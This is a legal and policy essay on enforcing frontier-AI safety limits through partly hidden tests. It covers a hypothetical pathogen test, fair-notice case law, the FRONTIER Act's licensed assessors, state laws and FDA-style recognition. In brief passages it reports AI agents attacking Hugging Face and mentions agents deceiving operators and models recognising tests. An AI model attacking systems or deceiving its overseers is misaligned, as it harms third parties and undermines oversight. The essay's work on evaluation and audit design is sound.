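Candidates see the questions when they take the test, so the regulations also have to control what they do afterwards. A candidate who copies or removes a test cannot apply for a pilot's certificate for a year. A candidate who fails gets a report that lists the topics they got wrong but not the questions, and needs more training and an instructor's approval before trying again. If the FAA denies an application for a certificate, the applicant can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency.

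The FAA also incorporated the Airman Certification Standards by reference in a 2024 rule about the practical test, which candidates take in an aircraft with an examiner. The FAA wrote these standards itself, so the rule is evidence that an agency can overcome OFR's presumption against incorporating its own publications. The Director approved incorporating the standards, which publicly describe what candidates must know and do but do not include the secret questions of the written test.

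The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for reactor operators is more explicit about how topics relate to questions. It lists 14 topics and requires the written examination to include a representative sample from them. An AI rule could use similar wording to make clear that the questions sample the required knowledge and do not define it.

### Fair notice

A public rule with a hidden test must still give people enough information to comply. The leading case is *General Electric v. EPA* (D.C. Circuit, 1995). General Electric serviced old electrical transformers in Georgia that contained PCBs, which are toxic. It cleaned the transformers with a solvent, distilled the used solvent to recycle most of it, and burned the PCBs that were left. EPA fined the company $25,000 because it thought the regulations required the company to burn the used solvent without distilling it first.

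The court accepted EPA's interpretation of its regulations but threw out the fine, because a company acting in good faith has to be able to identify the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. General Electric could not, since even EPA's offices had disagreed about what the rules meant.

Fair notice does not require an agency to reveal every test item. EPA did not have to tell Volkswagen which roads or speeds it would use in testing, because the ban on defeat devices was clear. But if a secret marking guide defined "real help" in the pathogen test, a developer could argue that it learned the standard only after failing.

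An agency could reduce this problem by publishing graded examples about a harmless organism. One answer might tell a user to consult a textbook on growing baker's yeast, while another identifies the mistake that ruined the user's yeast culture. If the agency explains why only the second answer counts as real help, developers can see how answers are graded without learning anything about pathogens.

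The agency would still face the notice problem if it refused permission to release a model instead of imposing a fine. In *Satellite Broadcasting v. FCC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit applied the same principle after the Federal Communications Commission rejected a licence application for breaking an unclear filing rule.

### Showing the data behind a limit

Even a clear limit can be unlawful if the agency hides the evidence for it. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement manufacturers challenged EPA's emission limits for new plants. EPA had relied on tests at existing plants but had not released the details in time for manufacturers to comment. The D.C. Circuit sent the limits back to EPA, objecting to rules based on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency".

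The same court applied this principle in *American Radio Relay League*. Amateur radio operators wanted to read the redacted parts of staff studies about interference from internet service over power lines, because those parts might undermine the Federal Communications Commission's conclusions.

People would want to know why the agency chose 1 percent for the pathogen test. Perhaps it had run trial versions on ten existing models and compared the scores with how much the models helped volunteers in a supervised experiment. It could publish the scores, the results of the experiment and how often the biologists disagreed without revealing any of the requests. If it published only the favourable trials, it would repeat the mistake in the radio case. It would also need to explain how it chose the requests, since critics cannot inspect them.

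The legal basis for this duty is less secure than its long history suggests. In the radio case, Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote separately that the *Portland Cement* rule is hard to find in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court could narrow the rule. Unless it does, an agency would take a serious risk by withholding the data behind an AI limit without a statute like the one that protected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

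### Contesting a result

A developer that fails a hidden test needs a way to find out whether the tester made a mistake. A biologist might misunderstand an answer, or a request might fall outside the topics in the rule. The developer could not detect either error from a score of 1.4 percent alone.

In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a presidential order that required Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence behind the decision and to have a chance to rebut it. It did not require the government to disclose classified evidence.

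If a court applied *Ralls* to the pathogen test, it might require the agency to show a developer the test's unclassified requests and the graders' reasons. Classifying the requests would strengthen the agency's case for withholding them, but would make it harder for the developer to find an expert allowed to read them.

The agency could show the disputed material to an outside expert who acts for the developer and promises not to share it with the people training the model. It should then retire the requests the expert has seen. If the agency has 2,000 requests and each dispute uses up 200, ten disputes would exhaust them, so it would have to budget for new requests as well as legal costs.

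### The pathogen test as a split rule

An agency could combine these designs to turn the invented pathogen test into a rule. A short version might look like this:

1. A covered developer must not release a frontier model that, with its safeguards switched off, gives real help in more than 1 percent of its answers to requests of the kind described in paragraph 2.
2. The requests ask for help with making or spreading a pathogen on a published federal list. They cover each stage of the work in fixed proportions, and the imagined user has a biology degree and ordinary laboratory equipment.
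3. An answer gives real help if it would let that user complete a step that they could not complete after a day of searching the internet. Two of three biologists must agree.
4. A laboratory tests the model using a named edition of a published method, which the rule incorporates by reference. It draws 200 requests from a confidential pool and sends each one five times.
5. The model passes if it has ten failures or fewer. If it has more, the laboratory repeats the test with 200 new requests. After a second result above ten, the agency presumes that the model breaks paragraph 1, but the developer can present evidence that it does not.
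6. The agency gives the developer written reasons and a score for each stage of the work. The developer's outside expert may read the requests, and the developer may ask for a hearing.

The second test is there because a model that meets the limit can fail the first by chance. If the 1,000 answers were statistically independent, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent, which meets the limit, would have more than ten failures about 42 percent of the time and would fail two tests in a row about 17 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 2 percent would still fail both about 98 percent of the time. Five answers to the same request are not really independent, so the actual test would be less precise.

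The agency would not need to incorporate everything. The table shows where each part could go.

| Part of the test | Where it would be | Could the rule incorporate it? | Main remaining objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty and 1 percent limit | Printed in the rule | No need | The agency must publish evidence for the limit |
| Description of the requests | Printed in the rule | No need | It may be too vague to give notice, or so detailed that developers train to it |
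| Procedure for running the test | Laboratory's published method | Yes, one edition at a time | Improvements need another rulemaking |
| Scoring rule, with harmless examples | Laboratory's published method | Yes | Biologists may still disagree about "real help" |
| Notes on grading dangerous answers | Confidential | No | Developers cannot easily check whether graders are consistent |
| Pool of requests | Confidential | No | The public cannot see what is missing |

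The agency could replace the test requests without another rulemaking, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its secret documents. Its legal position would be stronger than the Commission's, because new requests would not change the developer's duty. A plant that has to stop a larger bomb needs different barriers, but a developer should not need a different model when the laboratory draws new requests from the same population.

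That argument fails if the new requests are consistently harder. Before using the new requests, the laboratory could test them and the old ones on the same few models and publish the comparison. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the pool, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single request, so that a court could later check that the laboratory had not rewritten the pool after seeing a developer's model.

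Some of the method might have to stay secret so that models do not recognise the test. A developer could then argue that an undisclosed instruction, rather than a dangerous request, caused its model to fail. EPA's approach would help because the developer could rebut the presumption with its own tests under other realistic conditions. The agency would need to judge those tests carefully, since the developer would have chosen them.

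The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check the quality of the hidden requests. A biologist who reads the rule can see that it covers every pathogen on the list, but cannot tell whether the pool includes good requests about each one. The agency could appoint independent reviewers to inspect the pool and publish how many requests cover each pathogen and stage, unless those figures would help developers cheat. But the biologist would still have to trust the reviewers about whether the requests were good.

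## Legal routes that do not need incorporation

A private test can affect what a company must do even if the test's text never becomes law. Congress could license the organisations that run such tests. Legislatures can make developers publish which standards they use, or protect companies that follow an outside framework. An agency can announce that it will accept a standard as evidence of compliance. None of these routes involves the Director of the Federal Register or requires anyone to keep a copy of the test for public inspection.

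### Licensed assessors

The main bill in Congress on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), relies on independent verification organisations. These are private assessors that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. Obernolte and Trahan had released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. Under that draft, CAISI would have issued the licences, and frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed an assessor, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported some industry resistance to the draft's audits. The July bill requires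 an assessor only for developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

To get a licence, an organisation would file a plan with the Under Secretary. The plan would describe:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use;
- how it would recommend corrections and check that developers made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as the technology changed;
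- its subcontractors and the qualifications of its staff.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the organisation was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. A laboratory could put the pathogen test in its plan and start using it once it had a licence. The test would not become a rule, and another laboratory could get a licence with a different test.

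The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that new technology had made the assessor's methods obsolete. Other grounds include a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan and a loss of independence. An assessor could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception gives assessors a reason to report their doubts.

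Under licensing, a laboratory can replace a leaked test sooner than an agency that has incorporated the test into a regulation. In the earlier example, an agency that had incorporated the leaked requests needed until at least March 2028 to replace them. A licensed laboratory could use the new requests in September 2027, as soon as the biologists had finished them, as long as its plan explained how it would replace requests.

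The scheme itself would take longer to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, including minimum requirements for assessments, with public comment. Developers would not need an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed one with the capacity to take them on, so that duty would probably begin at least 18 months after the bill became law. If the minimum requirements made a private standard binding by citing it, the usual conditions on incorporation would apply.

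The federal government already uses private laboratories in a similar way for workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises laboratories, such as UL, that certify electrical equipment, and lists the test standards each may use. Manufacturers can buy these standards. Laboratories that test the same type of product usually apply the same standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, each assessor would propose its own methods, so a developer could look for the most lenient assessor. The main protection against this would be the Under Secretary's finding that every plan is adequate. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on the assessors' independence.

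The bill has made little visible progress. The House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He was responding to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On September 16, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members urged House leaders to act on AI legislation (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Neither committee appears to have voted on the bill since, and like the Pro Codes bills it will lapse when this Congress ends.

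### When a model fails an assessor's test

Suppose a licensed laboratory runs the pathogen test on a very large developer's model and finds real help in 14 of 1,000 answers. That result would exceed the 1 percent threshold, but the developer would not have broken the law. The bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, such as a material risk that it will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The threshold would be the laboratory's own way of judging part of that risk. The laboratory would also have to judge the model's benefits, which the pathogen test does not measure.

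If the laboratory delivered its report on March 1, the developer would have until March 15 to describe what it had done, or planned to do, about the recommended corrections. The laboratory would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. By March 31, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a report that included this opinion, and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the assessment.

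A developer that refused the laboratory access or missed these deadlines could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the bill sets no express penalty for rejecting the laboratory's corrections. The bill directs the Under Secretary to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that instruction is in a list of rules for assessors, so it may not give the Under Secretary power over developers.

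Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a developer from using or releasing a model. An assessor that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a renewable 90-day final order. The penalty for breaking an order could be up to $10 million per violation per day. No other official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A bad result on the government's classified cyber benchmark would therefore not block a release on that ground unless the Secretary issued an order.

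The bill would also give some published tests legal weight without incorporation. If the Secretary had published methods relevant to a risk, for example on the Commerce Department's website, officials would have to apply them to the developer's model before making the finding needed for a final order. This requirement would not apply to the developer.

### What the assessors could keep secret

The published copy of an assessment could leave out trade secrets and anything else that the developer or assessor reasonably needed to withhold for cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to describe what was missing and why. Only the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could start a review of a redaction they thought removed too much, so a biologist who suspected that a redaction hid a weak test could not. The Under Secretary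 would have to decide the review within 30 days.

The laboratory could probably keep the 200 requests secret from both the public and the developer. Its report would have to describe its methods, but the bill does not require it to show the developer each test item.

Three parts of the bill could still expose the requests. First, it exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act but does not mention licence plans. If a plan contained the requests, the laboratory would probably have to rely on the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. Second, state attorneys general could ask for assessment reports, and the federal exemption does not cover state public-records laws. The Under Secretary's rules on secure transmission might reduce that risk but could not change state law. Third, a developer that challenged a provisional order would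 be entitled to "all information on which the Secretary relied". If the Secretary relied on the model's answers to particular requests, the developer could presumably see those requests, and the laboratory would have to stop using them.

Congress could fix these problems fairly easily. The laboratory could also file a description of its pool of requests and let officials inspect the pool on its premises, if the Under Secretary's rules allowed it.

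### Proposals for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a more detailed version of outside assessment, in which third parties rigorously check developers' claims about safety and security using secure access to non-public information. In their view, an audit should cover the whole organisation, including models the company uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. A laboratory that ran only the pathogen test on a released model would miss most of this.

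Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An agency could use such levels to set how thorough an assessment must be and let the assessor choose the test items.

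The FRONTIER Act follows parts of this approach. Its assessments cover internal use, and assessors would have access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. But it does not define levels of assurance, so a good result could rest on a few weeks of checking or on several months. The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements to set a floor. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, US policy director of AVERI, the auditing research institute that Brundage leads, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted changes to the text.

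Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, prefers a larger role for the government. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the principles she released in October without bill text. Under these principles, NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and third parties would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. An aide suggested that national security experts might test whether a model can help design weapons, while outside organisations could test whether agents deceive their operators. Developers could expect a common standard instead of a different method from each assessor. But if NIST's standards were binding, each update would need a rulemaking unless Congress provided another way to update them.

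### Duties to disclose

Two state laws require AI developers to describe how they use outside standards, but neither names a standard that developers must follow. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar requirement.

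These laws can still make a private test binding if a developer includes it in its published framework, because the developer has to comply with that framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run the pathogen test before every release and to hold back any model that scores above 1 percent. If it skipped the test, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

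The developer can also weaken the commitments that bind it. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains any material change within 30 days. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate third-party evaluations" commits itself to very little. Disclosure laws are therefore strongest when competitors, customers and journalists compare the frameworks and embarrass companies that publish vague ones, but these laws do not ensure that the chosen tests are good.

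The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal duty for developers with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. These developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches, best practices and methods. They would also need an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks.

SB 53 can also give an outside document legal force more directly. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting safety incidents if its requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, and a developer that makes this choice but doesn't comply with the document violates state law. Advisory federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that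 chose it. A state could treat testing standards in the same way.

Congress may override these state duties. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside assessment or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. California could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but the summary would weaken that argument. The June draft was broader, covering any state law specifically about developing AI models, but it would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call (2026). The narrower clause in the July bill has no expiry date.

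### Safe harbours

Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while it substantially complies with a recognised framework. This can be the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. A company that follows the profile but learns of the violation from the attorney general would not qualify on this ground. The protection is therefore narrower than the safe harbour people often describe, which would cover any company that follows the AI Risk Management Framework.

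Texas separately protects companies that discover violations by testing, including red teaming. The law does not specify a test, so a developer could use the pathogen test, an open benchmark or its own hidden questions. The protection encourages companies to look for problems, but a company gets no more credit for a good test than for a poor one if both find the violation.

The Texas law also gives developers little incentive to run the safety tests discussed here, because it mostly prohibits intentional conduct, such as developing a system to encourage crime. A developer whose model accidentally helps someone make a pathogen probably has not violated the law.

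Because the law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, a new edition takes effect in Texas without any action by the state, and federal officials can change what earns protection there. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The profile is free, and it suggests more than 200 actions but requires none, so a court would have to decide how many amount to substantial compliance.

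Ohio's 2018 data security law handles new editions more carefully. A company that reasonably follows a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, has a defence if someone sues it over a data breach. When the publisher revises the framework, the company has one year to adapt. An AI safe harbour could use a shorter period, since a year is a long time for a leaked test to remain acceptable.

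### Recognition by an agency

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on more than a thousand private standards without making them compulsory, under a system Congress authorised in 1997. FDA keeps a public list of consensus standards for medical devices. A manufacturer seeking to sell a device can declare that it meets a listed standard instead of submitting all the evidence it would otherwise need on that point, or it can use another method and submit its own evidence. Falsifying a declaration is unlawful.

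Anyone can ask FDA to recognise a standard, and a 2016 law requires the agency to answer within 60 days and give its reasons. FDA can recognise all or part of a standard, and it can withdraw recognition later. In 2019, ISO issued a new edition of ISO 14971, its standard on managing the risks of medical devices. FDA recognised the new edition, and accepted declarations of conformity to the 2007 edition until December 2022, without having to amend a regulation.

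FDA also incorporates standards by reference. Its quality system rule, in force since February 2026, requires manufacturers to follow ISO 13485:2016, even if ISO publishes a new edition.

An AI agency could recognise a test method in the same way. A developer that used it could more easily prove that its model met a legal limit, while a developer that used another method would have to convince the agency that the results were equally reliable. The agency could set a date after which it would no longer accept a leaked or outdated test.

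FDA's system would not suit the hidden part of a test, however. Manufacturers need the full text of a standard to declare that they meet it, and often do the testing themselves. A developer testing its own model would have to see the 200 requests. The agency could solve this by accepting declarations only from an outside laboratory. FDA has a similar scheme, accepting results from accredited testing laboratories for some device standards. FDA's list is also limited to standards from nationally or internationally recognised standards organisations. A similar limit for AI would admit an ISO/IEC standard but probably exclude METR's protocol.

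The federal programme for certifying health records software gets around the fixed-edition rule differently. Its regulations incorporate particular editions of technical standards, but since 2020 the National Coordinator, an official in the Department of Health and Human Services, has been able to approve newer editions, usually in an annual round with public comment. Software companies may then certify their products to the newer edition or stay with the one in the regulations. The newer edition binds only companies that choose it, so it does not need the Director's approval.

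This works in health care because hospitals want software that can exchange data in current formats, so companies have a reason to upgrade. With an AI safety test, companies may have a reason not to. If the 200 requests in the first edition leaked, a developer with a risky model would prefer to keep using that edition. An optional update would mainly help companies that were likely to pass both editions. The agency would need the power FDA has to set a date after which it would reject the old test.

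### Comparing the routes

The third column of the table covers the leaked requests, whose replacements were ready on September 1, 2027. The dates for FDA and the health records programme assume that an AI agency copied their procedures and usual timetables.

| Route | What the public can read | When the new requests could count | If a company does not comply | Can test items stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
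| Licensed assessors, as in the FRONTIER Act | Minimum requirements, summaries and redacted reports | September 2027 | Penalties for blocking an assessment, but none for ignoring its advice | Mostly |
| Duty to disclose, as in SB 53 | The developer's framework, with redactions | When the developer decides | Penalty for breaking its own framework | Yes |
| Safe harbour, as in Texas | NIST's free profile | Immediately, since the law does not specify a test | It loses one defence | Yes |
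| Recognition, as at FDA | A free list of standards, most of which cost money | About November 2027 | It must supply other evidence | Only with an outside tester |
| Optional updates, as for health records | Both editions, often free | Around summer 2028, with the old edition still allowed | It cannot get certified | Only with an outside tester |

Disclosure and safe harbours protect secret items best because the government does not check the items or require every company to use them. FDA-style recognition gives developers clear notice of an accepted method and lets the agency reject an old one. Licensing is the only route in the table designed for hidden tests that officials have approved, but the bill's version cannot make a developer act on the result.

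### Private bodies and public power

The main objection to these arrangements is that private organisations would set requirements that companies must obey but the public cannot see. The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties, and courts have considered that limit in several industries.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Justice Sutherland called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the private parties' interests might conflict with those of the people they regulated. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised system in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

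The Court applied that distinction again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private non-profit estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set the companies' payments. The Court upheld the system six to three because the Commission made the final decision and the non-profit worked under its supervision. The estimates take effect if the Commission does nothing for 14 days, so the decision suggests that an agency can stay in control without reworking every private calculation. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the rule against private delegation was a separate constitutional limit.

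A dispute over Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, is closer to the problem of standards that change. Federal rules required private actuaries to certify that states paid health insurers enough, using standards written by a private board. In 2015 the board published a standard requiring the payments to cover a federal tax on insurers, which cost states hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), the Fifth Circuit upheld the arrangement, partly because federal officials had reviewed the board's standards and made the final decision on each state's contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, wrote that it raised an important constitutional question.

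These cases probably favour the FRONTIER Act as written. The Under Secretary would approve each assessor's methods and could order further assessments to check its findings, and only the Secretary could restrict a model. The assessors must be independent of the AI industry, which addresses the concern in *Carter Coal* about companies regulating their competitors. Because the bill sets no penalty for rejecting corrections, it is weaker as a safety measure but easier to defend constitutionally, since an assessor that can only give advice exercises little government power.

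The other routes raise fewer difficulties. SB 53 binds a developer to a private text, but that text is the developer's own framework. FDA officials choose which standards to recognise, and manufacturers can use alternatives. Texas's safe harbour covers frameworks from private bodies as well as NIST, but failing to follow them is not illegal.

If Congress made an assessor's corrections compulsory, the law would look more like a horse racing law that is still being disputed in court. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a private authority could not enforce federal racing rules when the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its decisions only afterwards, while two other appeals courts upheld the same law. The Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's judgment in June 2025 and told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. A compulsory correction would be legally safer if a developer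 could appeal to the Under Secretary before the correction took effect.

The complaint that the requirements would be unseen is better understood as one about fair notice and public accountability than about private delegation. In private delegation cases, courts consider whether a public official controls the private body, and an official who has read all 200 requests can exercise that control even if no one else has read them. Fair notice matters little while a failing result only leads to advice. But if a developer had to change its model because of the pathogen test, it would need the same published definitions and chance to contest a result as under a public rule with hidden test items.
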